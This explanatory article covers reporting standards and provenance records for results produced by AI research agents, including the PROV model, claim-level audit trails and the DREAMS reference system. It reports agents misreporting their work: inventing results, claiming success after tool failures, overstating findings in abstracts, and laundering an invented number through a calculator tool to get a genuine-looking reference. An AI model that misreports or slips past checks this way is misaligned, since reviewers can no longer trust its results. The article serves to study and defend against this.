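# Reporting standards for results produced by AI research agents

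## What a research agent does and what its report is for

A research agent is an AI system that chooses and carries out the steps of a study itself, using tools such as code execution and literature search. A full run ends with a report that sets out the question, method and results for people who did not watch the work. Many of these readers never see the code or logs. A reporting standard is an agreement on what the report must contain so that they can judge it.

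A research agent is built around a large language model (LLM), a program trained to predict text. A second program passes the model's commands to the tools and returns the results. According to Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026), an agent differs from a chatbot because it plans, breaking the goal it is given into steps, running them and correcting errors on the way. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, counts any LLM-driven system that carries out at least one stage of research, provided that the system and not a person picks the next action within that stage. This definition includes a literature-search agent but excludes a chatbot that a researcher prompts at every step.

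### One study, from question to report

In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question*, Fujimura (2026) ran a general-purpose coding agent (Codex with the model gpt-6.1-sol) five times and reported every run. The fifth run is useful to follow because the agent made a mistake that its own records exposed.

The agent started from about 7,300 words of instructions that named no topic and only hinted at societal problems that could be studied with public data. In its first hour it wrote 17 candidate questions, sent the best five to another AI model for criticism and settled on one about wetlands. Wetlands differ in their water regime, which is roughly how long and how often the ground is wet. The agent asked whether satellite embeddings help to match wetlands with similar regimes when terrain, surface water and drainage are already known. A satellite embedding is a list of numbers that condenses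 a year of satellite observations of a place. The agent stored its plan before running the experiments and wrote down a rule for qualifying the results before it had any.

The draft took nearly twelve hours of working time, most of it spent on tool calls and their results. In a tool call, the model writes a command, and the surrounding program executes it and returns the output as text. The trajectory is the full record of one run, containing the model's reasoning text, tool calls and tool outputs in order. Artifacts are the stored products of a run, such as result files, scripts, logs and datasets. *Beyond fabrication* (2026), a study of numbers in agent-written papers, draws on a public release in which each submission included the paper's source text, the code, the configuration files, the logs and every result file the agent wrote. Only some of the agent programs also supplied the trajectory.

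A number can be wrong from the moment a script produces it. The Kempner Institute's *Agentic AI in Research*, a handbook page for researchers at Harvard, warns of code that scores well without doing what the text describes, for example because of test data leakage. Even if the report copies the score exactly, its description of the score is false. A value saved without its unit, its experimental condition or the run that produced it is incompletely described.

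Long runs can also lose information, because a model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. When the window is nearly full, the surrounding program has a model summarise the work so far, discards the older text and continues from the summary, a process called context compaction. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, argue that progress stored on disk mostly survives, because the agent can open the files again. Information that was only in the conversation is at risk. On their software-building tasks, the first summary dropped, on average, about one of the three rules that the agents had to obey. According to *Facts as First Class Objects* (2026), specific numerical values are among the first details lost when a model compresses text.

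Compaction can also add material. *Prune the Summary, Not the History* (Min and Chen, 2026) examined 667 summaries produced by a widely used compaction prompt. A judge model looked for the source of each of the 26,881 entries in the tool outputs or the previous summary, and found none for 17.9% of them. The share was 3.4% for exact identifiers and 67.7% for open to-do items. Min and Chen treat these shares as upper bounds, and their tasks involved everyday applications, not research. Still, the Codex program that Fujimura used also prompts for next steps in its summaries. Once a summary has replaced the history, an agent cannot tell what a tool returned from what the summariser inferred, so it can mistake an estimate for a measurement.

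In three of the five runs, Fujimura saw the agent become slightly confused after compaction. It treated a message it had already answered as new and extended its own deadline by up to 260 seconds. This did not harm the science, but the error went into the run's own records, so Fujimura took all times from the supervising program's separate records.

The agent then writes the report, sometimes from notes. The AI Scientist, a system described in *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2026), fills in a blank paper template section by section from its notes and plots. When a number passes through notes, the model may retype it, round it or attach it to the wrong thing. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) documents an example in which an agent pruned a small neural network, setting half its connections to zero, to save energy. The agent reported that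 the pruned network used about 596 picojoules, but its result file held 1191.4, exactly the value for the unpruned network. It had halved the figure in prose, assuming the hardware would skip the missing connections, and no code had computed the halved figure. Some agents insert computed values through macros, short commands in the paper's source text, which reduces retyping, but the model can still describe the value wrongly.

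The numbers in the wetland study were sound. A reviewer model from a different family reran the work from its records and reproduced the draft byte for byte. But the draft's abstract made an unsupported claim that the embeddings brought an improvement. (A claim is a single statement in a report that can be true or false, often with a number in it.) The planned controls included shuffled embeddings, which are no longer matched to the places they describe, and these changed the outcome as much as the real ones did. The agent had not applied its own qualification rule. After the review, it rewrote the main result to state that it had not established any gain from the embeddings.

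### Three questions about a result

A reader can ask whether a result is true, whether someone else can repeat it, and where it came from, and the answers often differ. The reviewer could trace the wetland draft to stored files and reproduce its numbers, but the headline claim did not follow from them. The figure of 596 picojoules might turn out to be roughly right on hardware that does skip zeros, but no run produced it, and a reader who looks for its source in the runs will find a different number.

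Rerunning an agent's stored scripts repeats the calculation, while starting the agent again from the same instructions repeats the study. Repeated studies can agree very weakly. Fujimura's five runs had the same instructions apart from a version label and run number, and they ended in five different questions. Dral, Nawaz and Ullah (2026) note in *Science Done on a Machine by a Machine*, their survey of agents for computational chemistry, that even on a fixed task an agent may succeed once and fail the next time. Anyone who calls an agent's result reproducible has to say whether they mean the scripts or the whole run.

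A report can fully show where its claims came from by linking each one to the file, run or publication behind it. It can also help readers repeat the work by including materials such as code, data and random seeds (the starting values that fix a program's random choices). No list of required contents can guarantee that the claims are true, but a reader who knows where a number came from at least knows where to start checking. Every claim needs its own link. Vivek Natarajan, who helps lead work on Google DeepMind's Co-Scientist agent, observes that one invented claim on page ten can invalidate an entire output.

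### What stands behind a human report, and behind an agent's

People rarely rerun a colleague's study before they believe it. They rely on being able to question the author, who has a reputation to lose. They also expect methods described well enough for another specialist to follow, data they can ask to inspect, and review by referees before publication. These safeguards discourage carelessness and give other people some chance of finding it, but they don't guarantee a correct result.

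An agent is less able than a human author to answer for its report. Readers can question the model after the run, but it can answer reliably only from records that someone kept. Without them, it can give no more than a plausible account of what it did. A model that starts each study afresh also has no career to protect. *A Society of Researchers* (2026) proposes persistent agents subject to explicit institutions for review and reputation, which would provide part of what is missing. For now, accountability rests with people. The Kempner Institute holds its researchers responsible for whatever they publish, however they produced it. In *Autonomous scientific discovery*, Guo, Di and colleagues (2026) leave accountability and critical judgment with humans even in the research systems they foresee. But the accountable person may know no more about a given step than the reader does.

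The main advantage of an agent's work is that its methods and data are in principle easier to inspect than a human's. A laboratory notebook holds only what its owner thought worth writing down, whereas an agent acts through text and tool calls, so the surrounding program can log every command, output and abandoned attempt with little extra effort. Fujimura's agent also had to keep a timeline, a list of claims with the evidence for each, and a single command that regenerates the reported numbers, tables and figures. The AI reviewer with access to all this rated the verifiability of every first draft at 5 out of 5. Two other AI reviewers, which saw only the final papers, gave average ratings of 4.3 and 2.8. The comparison is loose because the models and the versions of the papers differed, but it is hard to see how a reviewer could check a calculation from the text alone.

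The record is useful only if someone keeps it and releases it. Ding and colleagues examined 24 research systems and found that 83% had released code, while 38% had released the random seeds or execution traces needed to reproduce a run. On two of the benchmarks that Salle and colleagues used, the average run produces several hundred thousand tokens (words or pieces of words), and few readers will read that much. An agent's report therefore has to direct readers to the relevant parts of the record as well as state the findings. If a sentence gives a number and names the result file, a reader can check that number without reading the rest of the record.

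### Paper-writing agents from 2024 to late 2026

Ding and colleagues trace machines that run experiments back to the Robot Scientist programme, which two decades ago automated the cycle of hypothesis, experiment and interpretation in yeast genomics. It logged its hypotheses and their origins in machine-readable form so that others could audit each claim. Ding and colleagues judge that later LLM systems can carry out the same cycle but lack this checking.

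The AI Scientist, introduced in 2024 by Sakana AI and university researchers, generated research ideas, ran experiments and wrote machine-learning papers. The first version relied on code templates written by people, which a later version didn't need. In 2025 the team (Yamada and colleagues) selected three papers from the system's larger output and submitted them, with the organisers' consent, to a workshop at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. One received an average score of 6.33, above the workshop's average acceptance threshold, and the team then withdrew it as planned. The workshop accepted 70% of submissions, and the team judged that none of the three papers met the standard of the main conference.

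People played a larger part in some other early successes. Zochi, a system from the company Intology, had a paper accepted at ACL 2025, a language-research conference, but humans helped with the manuscript and the replies to reviewers, according to *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026). *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science* (Bianchi, Queen and colleagues, 2025) describes the first conference with AI agents as primary authors and reviewers and humans as their partners in both roles. One of the papers accepted there came from a project that had tried four research ideas. The other three failed during implementation or evaluation, according to *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet*.

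By the second half of 2026, an ordinary coding assistant could write a paper without specially built software. *Spark-to-Paper* (2026) packages the whole process as skills, which are written procedures that the assistant loads when it needs them. In *ScientistTwo*, Nam, Yoon and colleagues (2026) gave Google's system 107 problems from published AI research. It improved on the best human result in 86 of them, with a paper and a codebase for each. They also audited the papers by rerunning the code and checking the references, and found that none of the 1,814 references were invented. Agents have also moved beyond purely computational work. In *Collaborative AI agents for autonomous experimental research with solid-state quantum spins* (2026), a group of agents chose a research question and took measurements on a diamond-based quantum instrument, within operating limits that people had set.

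Dral and colleagues counted four new agent systems for computational chemistry in 2024, 17 in 2025 and 40 in 2026 up to 8 August, and they regard the total of 61 as a lower bound. Most of these systems handle a single calculation or computer experiment, and only a few go as far as producing a paper. Figures for the number of agent-written papers are harder to find. Torres (2026) reports in *No. 028* that the preprint server arXiv received roughly 40,400 submissions in September 2026, up from 9,900 ten years earlier. arXiv attributes the growth to AI and now limits each submitter to two papers a month, but its total includes papers by people who used AI lightly or not at all.

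### What a standard covers

A reporting standard specifies what a report should contain. It does not prescribe how to conduct the study, and a report can fully meet the standard and still reach a wrong conclusion. A journal may require the standard for publication, and a funder may write it into a grant. A laboratory can put it in a handbook, as the Kempner Institute did when it asked that every claim be accompanied by its evidence from the moment the agent produces the claim.

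Tool builders can enforce reporting standards most directly, because software can attach the source of a number automatically or refuse to finish a report that contains an unsourced number. Instructions alone are weaker. Fujimura's agent was instructed to record the evidence for each claim and did so, but its draft abstract did not follow the rule it had written for itself until a reviewer with the records caught the omission. Norms that nobody has adopted yet are weaker still. Dral and colleagues want every paper on a chemistry agent to state the cost of each run, including failed attempts, but most of the systems in their survey have no cost figures.

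## Provenance: recording where each result came from

A provenance annotation is a mark on a claim that identifies the run, file or publication the claim came from. It can be a file name in a footnote or an identifier that only software reads.

DREAMS, a research agent that runs simulations of materials, shows why results need a provenance record. One of its test problems is to calculate how much more strongly carbon monoxide binds to one kind of site on a platinum surface than to another. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *DREAMS*, give the agent's answer as 0.104 electronvolts (eV). The project's web page, the University of Michigan's *DREAMS*, gives 0.1078 eV for the same surface, coverage and physical approximation. A human expert got 0.108 eV, so the agent was off by nearly 4% according to the paper, or by 0.2% according to the web page. The team ran the problem several times, and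 the web page's figure may be an average or come from a later run. Readers cannot tell, because neither table identifies the run behind its figure.

Reports often contain citations and activity logs, which can look like provenance annotations. A citation usually points to a whole publication. If it gives the exact place, it can serve as the annotation for a value taken from the literature, but a number that the agent computed during the study has no publication to cite. An activity log lists what the agent did, in order, without linking any entry to a sentence in the report. It can also include a lot of real work that doesn't support any conclusion. For example, the University of Michigan's *DREAMS-OER* describes a larger version of the agent, built to screen catalysts. That version was told to keep a supercomputer busy, and it learned to submit simulations without reading the results.

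A code release lets other people run the program, but the code alone doesn't show which settings, input data and version produced the number in the paper's abstract. A provenance annotation doesn't prove that a number is correct, since it may accurately point to a script that has a bug.

### The PROV model on one number

*PROV-DM* (2013), from the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), provides a common vocabulary for such records. It defines provenance as a record of who was involved in producing and delivering data or any other thing, what they used and what they did. The model has three basic types. An entity is a thing with some fixed aspects, such as a file, a number or a printed book. An activity occurs over a period of time and uses or produces entities. An agent bears some responsibility for an activity or an entity and may be a person, an organisation or software, so the term is broader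 than "research agent".

Take the 0.104 eV. DREAMS calculates the binding energy at each site with a tool that requires exactly three simulation outputs: the bare surface, the lone molecule, and the surface with the molecule on it. It then takes the difference between the two sites. A PROV record of that last step would contain these relations:

| PROV relation | What it links | For the 0.104 eV |
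|---|---|---|
| used | an activity to an entity it drew on | The subtraction used the binding energies at the two sites |
| wasGeneratedBy | an entity to the activity that produced it | The subtraction produced the value 0.104 eV |
| wasDerivedFrom | an entity to an earlier entity that influenced it | The value depends on the two binding energies, and each of those on three simulation outputs |
| wasAssociatedWith | an activity to a responsible agent | The software agent for simulations carried out the subtraction |
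| wasAttributedTo | an entity to a responsible agent | The value came from the same software agent |
| actedOnBehalfOf | an agent to the agent it works for | The software agent worked for the research group, which keeps some responsibility |

A reader follows such a record backwards, from a result to its sources. In W3C's *PROV Model Primer* (2013), a blogger suspects an error in a newspaper's chart of crime figures. She traces the record from the article to the chart, then to figures grouped by region, and finally to a government dataset. The error could have entered at any of these steps. She also learns who grouped the figures and drew the chart, and for which company.

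Agents often overwrite their files. PROV treats each version of a file as a separate entity, so a record can point to the results as they stood when the agent read them, even if the file has since changed. In PROV, an activity can use one entity and generate another without the second being derived from the first. W3C gives the example of a painter who mixes paint that never reaches the canvas. An agent that opens five result files and then writes a sentence reporting a number has used all five, but a list of opened files does not show which one the number came from. PROV provides a way to record the source but does not specify how to determine it.

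### Robot scientists wrote their hypotheses as logic

The Robot Scientist programme kept records of this kind long before LLMs. Its machine Adam, which went into service at the end of 2005, looked for the genes behind known yeast enzymes that biologists had not matched to a gene. *Towards Robot Scientists for autonomous scientific discovery* (Sparkes, Aubrey and colleagues, 2010) explains that each hypothesis was a logical statement linking a gene to an enzyme class. For example, encodesORFtoEC('YBR166C', '1.1.1.25') means that the gene YBR166C encodes an enzyme of class 1.1.1.25. From this statement and a model of yeast metabolism, Adam derived a testable prediction that a certain nutrient should affect the growth of yeast that lacks the gene. It then ran the experiment with robot arms and analysed the growth curves.

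*On the formalization and reuse of scientific research* (King, Liakata and colleagues, 2011) describes the resulting record of the whole investigation. The record contains 9,312 research units in a tree ten levels deep and takes up several hundred megabytes. One path runs from the whole investigation down through one enzyme, one gene and one nutrient to a single replicate with more than 300 observations. A robot produces such a record as a by-product of the way it works. But King and colleagues see reporting standards for human biologists as a compromise between what would ideally be recorded and what working scientists can reasonably be expected to write down.

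Even this record did not guarantee correct conclusions. Sparkes and colleagues report that Adam was wrong about one of the 20 hypotheses it tested. After experiments with 11 nutrients, it concluded that the gene YIL033C encodes a glutaminase, a type of enzyme. The error came from the model Adam used to interpret its observations. The gene helps to regulate metabolism, which could explain the same growth pattern, but the model left out that kind of regulation.

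### Why a log of actions is not enough

Adam's conclusions were statements in a database, so software could link each one to its observations. An LLM agent writes its conclusions as prose, so the link between a sentence and a measurement has to be made another way. Yin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Artifact-Centered Claim-Aware Observability for Autonomous Scientific Agents*, sketch the typical log of a paper-writing agent as a tree of model and tool calls with more than 800 events. Every event is faithfully recorded, but none is marked as a scientific claim or as evidence for one.

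*From Fluent to Verifiable* (Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) uses an outside evaluation of the AI Scientist to show how long it can take to trace a claim to its source. The agent had tried to make neural network training more efficient. Its method raised accuracy but needed 23% more computation and 18% more time, yet the agent still claimed improved efficiency in its report. The logs contained the code that ran and its results, and the evaluators spent hours going through both to work out how the claim had arisen.

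Rasheed and colleagues call an agent auditable only if independent reviewers can verify its claims with far less effort than it took to generate them. The reviewers may use the report, a structured provenance record and the cited sources. If they have to rerun experiments or reconstruct the reasoning from logs, the agent is not auditable. This demanding definition becomes harder to meet as agents get faster, because an hour of checking is too much for a report generated in minutes.

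Two groups propose giving each claim its own record. Rasheed and colleagues propose claim-level auditability, in which the records form a graph that runs from sources through reasoning steps to claims. Yin and colleagues propose a claim-aware event trace, an append-only log that records claims as artifacts alongside drafts, datasets and code.

| Item | Rasheed and colleagues | Yin and colleagues |
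|---|---|---|
| Claim | identifier, statement, position in the report | identifier, run, kind, creation time, the content or a reference to it |
| Evidence | identifier, address of the source, excerpt, time | the same fields as for a claim |
| Link from evidence to claim | relation (supports, contradicts, refines or prerequisite); for support, a strength from 0 to 1 | both identifiers, the exact place in the evidence, the value or rule taken from it, its role |
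| Step in between | identifier, the inference, its type (deduction, induction or synthesis), the model that made it | identifier, type of operation, inputs, outputs, which worker or tool did it, time |
| Check | the strength on the link | what the check judged, the checker and its version, the verdict, time |
| Selection and human intervention | no separate record | what entered or left the selected set and under which rule; who intervened, how and with what effect |

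The reasoning steps in the graph may not show how the model reached a claim, because a model can write down an inference it didn't use. A reviewer can still judge whether the stated inference holds, which is what matters for the claim.

Rasheed and colleagues define four measures on their graph. Provenance coverage is the share of claims with a complete path back to sources. Provenance soundness is the share of cited claim–source pairs in which the source entails the claim, judged against a threshold that each field sets. Contradiction transparency is the share of conflicts between sources that the system detects and reports. Audit effort is the average number of minutes an expert needs to verify a claim.

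In the paper's constructed example, an agent uses four sources to make three claims about whether language models answer more accurately when they can look things up. Without recorded reasoning, one claim in three has a complete path (coverage 0.33), one citation in four holds up (soundness 0.25), and two contradictions stay hidden (transparency 0). With the full graph, all three measures rise to 1. These figures illustrate the definitions and are not measurements of a real system. Contradiction transparency will be the hardest to compute in practice, because someone first has to find the conflicts that the agent missed.

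Yin and colleagues give the example of a draft that falsely claims a new method improves accuracy by 4.2 percentage points. The trace first registers the experiment log and the draft as artifacts. An extraction step then registers the sentence as a claim and links it to a row and a value in the log's metrics table. A numeric checker compares the claimed value with the logged one and marks the claim as unsupported because they do not match. A reviewer who asks for all unsupported claims immediately gets this one, with the claimed and actual values side by side.

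Every final claim in the trace needs a link to evidence, a record of a failed check or an explicit label as unsupported. Each verdict must include the version of the checker that produced it. A later checker's verdict may differ, but it must not overwrite the earlier one. If the team withholds a file for privacy, the trace must still record that the file exists, so that reviewers can distinguish private evidence from missing evidence. Teams can export the trace to PROV, with artifacts as entities and operations as activities, but Yin and colleagues warn that the export will lose the links between claims and evidence unless those links have their own explicit fields.

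### How DREAMS ties a number to its source

The DREAMS team is building many of these ideas into a working agent. The project's web page, the University of Michigan's *Transparency, Provenance, and Trustworthiness*, describes the mechanism as current development that is not part of the published paper.

The DREAMS agent uses density functional theory, which computes a material's properties from the behaviour of its electrons. Before a main calculation, it chooses numerical settings, such as an energy cutoff and the fineness of a grid, by varying each one until the result stops changing. An early version of the agent invented final results and inputs for later steps, did arithmetic without a tool, reported success when a tool had returned a failure, and reused values that were no longer valid.

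The current version works as follows:

1. The agent calls a tool. The call must include a reason of two or three sentences for every setting, and a context that names the part of the study it belongs to. Both are required fields in the tool's input format, so the agent cannot skip them as it might skip an instruction.
2. The tool runs, and the program stores the result as an artifact. This contains the value, the name of the tool, all the settings, a description, and the reasons and context. The program then issues a unique reference. Only a tool call can create one.
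3. The artifact also lists the references of the earlier results it came from, called its parents. These links join into a graph that runs from the starting inputs to the report.
4. People can mark settings as sensitive if they affect the answer. For each of these, the agent must cite the earlier result that supplied the value. Software checks that this result exists and that the two values are equal.
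5. The supervisor, the agent that plans the work, names in advance which results the report must contain, so that an inconvenient one cannot quietly disappear. Every reported number carries a reference. If a number comes from a raw output file, the extraction tool demands the snippet that contains it and compares the two.
6. A judge, which is a separate LLM agent, goes through the finished report. For each sensitive setting, fixed code first repeats the checks on existence and value. The judge then considers whether the cited source makes sense.

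The last step is necessary because a reference can pass both mechanical checks and still be wrong. For example, the judge rejects a grid setting that cites the energy cutoff test, even if the numbers happen to agree. During development, it caught a value whose reference led to an input file when the computed result was in the output file.

The team tested five models as the judge on 145 cases, of which 62 were legitimate results and 83 were fakes written to look convincing. Each model judged every case three times, and its majority verdict counted. Fable 5 approved 3 fakes and flagged 1 legitimate result. Sonnet 4.6 approved only 1 fake but flagged 10 legitimate results, while Sonnet 4.5 approved 7 fakes and flagged 8 legitimate results. The other two models each approved between 1 and 7 fakes and flagged between 1 and 10 legitimate results.

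These results are good, but they probably overstate the judge's accuracy. The team tuned the judge's rules on the same cases and reread every disagreement to see whether the judge or the test case was wrong, so the judge will likely make more errors on new material. Fakes also made up more than half of the cases, but they should be much rarer in practice. If 1 value in 100 were fake, then at the test's error rates Fable 5 would catch about 96 of the 100 fakes in 10,000 values and raise about 160 false alarms. Sonnet 4.6 would catch 99 and raise about 1,600 false alarms, each of which someone would have to check.

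In the one run for which the University of Michigan gives a breakdown, the judge used 515,887 of 4,990,911 tokens, or about a tenth.

### The argument for marking every claim

The argument for per-claim provenance has four premises, and they are not equally strong.

Readers cannot tell from the text of a report whether a number came from a run, because an invented value looks the same as a computed one. The early failures of DREAMS show that agents produce both.

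One claim in a report can be wrong while the claims around it are correct. The agent that reported 596 picojoules for its pruned network had a genuine result file, but the file contained a different value. In Fujimura's wetland study, every number was reproducible, but the abstract claimed too much. An assurance about the whole report, such as a link to the code, does not help a reader find the faulty claim.

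Recording a result's source while the agent works takes less effort than reconstructing it later. When a tool returns a value, the program running the agent can identify which call produced it. A few hours later, after context compaction, the agent may not be able to. Rasheed and colleagues give a time of milliseconds per claim for automated graph checks, compared with the hours that evaluators spent on the AI Scientist, but they did not measure both on the same reports. The judge's share of tokens in DREAMS is a firmer figure, though it comes from a single run and covers only the checking.

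Following a link to the source of a result takes less work than redoing the analysis. This is clearest for a number, because the reader only has to open a file and compare two values. Interpretations take more work to check, because the reader also has to judge whether the source supports them. For example, a reader who follows a claim of "improved efficiency" to a table of accuracies still has to notice that the table doesn't measure efficiency.

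If the premises hold, an agent's report should link each claim to its source, and the system should create the link when the claim arises. The argument is strongest for numbers and weaker for inferred statements, where one sentence may rest on dozens of results. It also leaves open how finely to divide a report into claims, which Yin and colleagues call the hardest open question. To limit the overhead, they suggest lightweight identifiers for most artifacts and full evidence links only for selected claims.

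### Results that check themselves

Some results seem not to need a record of where they came from. In July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture that he had found with the model Fable 5, according to Monash Lens' *'hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx'*. As stated in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), a post on Terence Tao's blog What's new, the conjecture is about maps that use polynomial formulas to turn n complex numbers into n others. The Jacobian determinant of such a map describes how it stretches volume near each point. The conjecture is that if this determinant is a non-zero constant, the map has an inverse that is also polynomial.

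The counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture is an explicit map in three variables, so readers can confirm that the conjecture is false without the agent's trajectory. They can check it by computing the Jacobian determinant and showing that the map has no inverse, for instance by finding two points that it sends to the same place. Quantum Calculus' *Jacobian conjecture solution* gives short Mathematica code for this. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, independently verified the map in Isabelle/HOL, a program that checks every step of a proof.

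When a proof checker has verified a result, a reporting standard should accept the formal proof in place of a record of how the result was produced. The annotation then needs only a pointer to the proof file and the exact statement that the checker accepted. Readers need that statement because a valid formal proof can prove something slightly different from the claim in the report.

A certificate also leaves open how a result was found and what explains it. Ramos and colleagues rely on Alpöge's announcement when they say that Akhil Mathew prompted the question and that the AI's work led to the map. Zepeda-Rodriguez, Kreinovich and Phuong (2026), in *Jacobian Conjecture*, note that the counterexample came without an explanation, and they can account for which combinations of variables appear in it but not yet for the coefficients. Most claims in agents' reports have no certificate at all.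 For example, nobody can confirm a neural network's energy use by inspecting the reported number.

### Traces that nobody reads

The University of Michigan reports that the provenance graph of a single DREAMS-OER run has 449 nodes and 702 links. Few referees will browse it, and Yin and colleagues concede that a trace could become one more artifact that reviewers ignore.

A structured record lets a reviewer check results without reading the whole trace. Software can go through every link and list the claims that lack evidence or fail a check, and the reviewer can then look at those and a few other important claims. Reading the trace directly sometimes reveals problems too. The DREAMS-OER developers read back through their agent's history and discovered that it was submitting simulations and ignoring the results. They have since designed a gate that lets the agent pause only after it has recorded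 a decision on every candidate with finished simulations and listed the jobs that support each decision.

*From Experiments to Expertise* (Huang, 2026) describes a case in which links to source data made it possible to correct a mistake, but a warning did not stop an agent from repeating it. Huang's platform, QMatSuite, stores what agents learn from materials simulations with links to the source calculations. In a study of iron, an agent recommended a low value for one setting because it gave the best match with the literature. The data were correct, but the match was accidental, because the result was stable only at higher values. In a separate review session, the same model went back to the data, saw the mistake and replaced the recommendation. Yet in all six later sessions on iron, the agent copied the old value from the best-scoring earlier result and ignored the warning attached to it.

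Yin and colleagues propose an experiment to test whether traces save human reviewers time, but they have no results from it. People would review agent-written papers with and without traces, and the experiment would compare how long they take to find unsupported claims and how much they agree on the causes.

### Annotations that the agent invents

If a model generates the file name cited for a number the same way it generated the number, the citation deserves no more trust than the number. It may even do harm, because a precise reference gives the impression that someone has checked the number.

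DREAMS deals with this by having the program issue references, which the model can only pass on. The model can leave a reference out, which stops the run, or attach the wrong one, which the value check or the judge may catch. University of Michigan researchers say the agent cannot make up a reference that passes both mechanical checks.

This is true, but an agent can get around it, for example by inventing a number and passing it through a calculator tool, which returns it as a genuine tool output with a genuine reference. The judge test includes fakes made this way. Checking the calculator's inputs should expose them, because the invented number doesn't come from any earlier result, but the check has to go back at least one step beyond the cited artifact.

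An agent that can write to its own record could also change it afterwards. Yin and colleagues recommend signed entries and hash chains, in which each entry contains a fingerprint of the one before, so that a later change breaks the chain. These measures make it harder to change the record without being noticed, but they don't improve a bad checker.

The provenance record itself needs a stated origin. PROV supports this with bundles, which are sets of provenance statements that have their own provenance. For an agent's report, the most useful thing to record in that provenance is whether the surrounding program wrote the annotations during the run or the model supplied them afterwards.

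## Telling computed values from retrieved and recalled ones

A reader can conclude different things from a number depending on the source given in its provenance annotation. A number from a simulation the agent ran is new evidence, while one copied from a handbook shows only that somebody published it. A model can also write down a number from memory, in which case the reader has no evidence for it until someone looks it up.

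### Four origins

| Origin | Definition | What a reader may conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Computed value | A number that a tool produced during the study being reported | This procedure gave this number with these inputs. The procedure may still be wrong |
| Retrieved value | A number that the agent took from a publication or database it opened during the study | The source contains this number. Its correctness depends on the people who published it |
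| Recalled value | A number that the model supplies from its training, with no source opened | The number may resemble something in the training data. Someone has to check it before relying on it |
| Inferred statement | A conclusion that the agent draws by combining computed, retrieved or recalled material | The conclusion is as good as its weakest input and the reasoning that joins them |

The labels describe how a value was obtained during the study. A number in a database may come from a large calculation, but an agent that looks it up has retrieved it. If the agent operates a laboratory instrument, the readings count as computed values, because a tool produced them during the study.

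A single answer often mixes values from several origins. In *Materials research with a general-purpose agent*, Pires, Cavignac and colleagues (2026) connected a commercial coding agent to their database of about 15 million calculations on crystals and asked it for a solar-cell material that nobody had tried. When the agent had all their tools, it took its numbers from them. In a second run, they removed some of the tools, and the agent proposed a compound of potassium, copper, zirconium and sulfur. The database listed its band gap, roughly the lowest energy of light it can absorb, as 0.90 eV. The agent argued that the real gap was between 1.3 and 1.9 eV, by analogy with similar compounds whose measured gaps it quoted from memory.

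The agent inferred that range and gave more weight to several recalled values than to a retrieved one. It disclosed that it was quoting from memory, so a reader knows which numbers to look up first. Pires and colleagues ran each question once, so their examples don't show how often agents make this disclosure.

### When agreement with the literature is evidence

Reports often support a calculation by noting that it agrees with published work. The agreement is evidence only if the published value did not influence the calculation and was not reported in place of its result.

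A small example with invented numbers shows how much depends on this. Suppose that a sound calculation comes close to the correct published value 90% of the time, and a faulty one 5% of the time. Agreement is then 18 times as likely if the calculation is sound. Now suppose there is also a 20% chance that the agent copied the published value or adjusted its work until the two matched. Sound calculations now agree 92% of the time and faulty ones 24% of the time, so the ratio falls below 4. In general it is

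(c + (1 − c)p) / (c + (1 − c)q),

where p and q are the chances that a sound and a faulty calculation agree on their own, and c is the chance that the published value leaked in. At c = 0.5 the ratio is about 1.8. At c = 1 it is exactly 1, and agreement tells the reader nothing.

A published value can influence a computed result even if the agent doesn't copy it. An agent may choose the numerical setting whose result best matches the literature, as the agent in Huang's study of iron did, or keep trying until the result looks familiar. In both cases the final number is a real tool output, so even the references that DREAMS enforces would not reveal the problem.

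Huang (2026), in *Towards grounded autonomous research*, had agents reproduce 111 published papers in computational physics. A fresh agent read each paper in full, planned and ran the calculations, and compared the results. The agents' values came within 5% of the published ones for 75.8% of 571 numerical claims. Huang argues that no invented number can survive this procedure, because a calculation either reproduces the published value or does not. But each agent had seen the published values before it began calculating, and it also decided which claims were within its scope. The agreement would be stronger evidence if the agents had fixed their settings and recorded their results before seeing the published values.

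The disagreements are more informative. One paper gave 571 meV for the splitting between two electron bands in a single layer of tungsten disulfide. The agent calculated 429 meV and kept its figure. As a control, it reproduced the paper's value for the related molybdenum compound to within 2%. Only afterwards did the agent receive experimental values of 400 to 410 meV, which were much closer to its result than to the paper's. In this case, at least, the agent had not replaced its calculation with the published number.

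### Silicon's lattice constant

A value reported as computed can be suspicious because it is too accurate. The lattice constant of silicon is the edge length of the cube that repeats throughout the crystal. When it is calculated with density functional theory, the result depends on the functional, the approximation used for the interaction between electrons. *Semiconductor Physics* (2020) notes that PBE, a standard functional, consistently overestimates the lattice constants of semiconductors.

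The table's calculated values and corrected experimental value come from *Assessing the Performance of Recent Density Functionals for Bulk Solids* (Csonka, Perdew and colleagues, 2009). The room-temperature measurement comes from NIST's *Fundamental Physical Constants*.

| Value for silicon | Lattice constant (Å) |
|---|---|
| Calculated with LDA, an older and simpler functional | 5.403 |
| Calculated with PBE | 5.466 |
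| Calculated with PBEsol, a version of PBE adapted to solids | 5.431 |
| Calculated with AM05, another functional suited to solids | 5.431 |
| Measured at 22.5 °C | 5.431 |
| Measured, then corrected to a motionless crystal at absolute zero | 5.416 |

Suppose an agent reports that its PBE calculation gave 5.431 Å, in excellent agreement with experiment. A proper PBE calculation should give about 5.466 Å, 0.035 Å or 0.6% more. Programs differ slightly, but Csonka and colleagues cite an independent test in which other software gave PBE values that differed from theirs by 0.009 Å on average. The reported number is therefore probably not a sound PBE result.

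The value 5.431 is suspicious only because it is labelled "PBE". The agent may have written down the experimental value from memory or from a web page. It may also have run PBEsol or AM05 and named the wrong functional, or used settings so coarse that two errors cancelled. The stored input file shows which functional was used, and the output file shows whether the run produced 5.431.

The match is also odd because a standard calculation describes atoms at rest, while real atoms vibrate even at absolute zero, which makes the crystal expand slightly. Warming it to room temperature expands it further. A perfect calculation for motionless atoms would therefore give 5.416 Å, and PBEsol matches the room-temperature measurement to three decimal places by coincidence.

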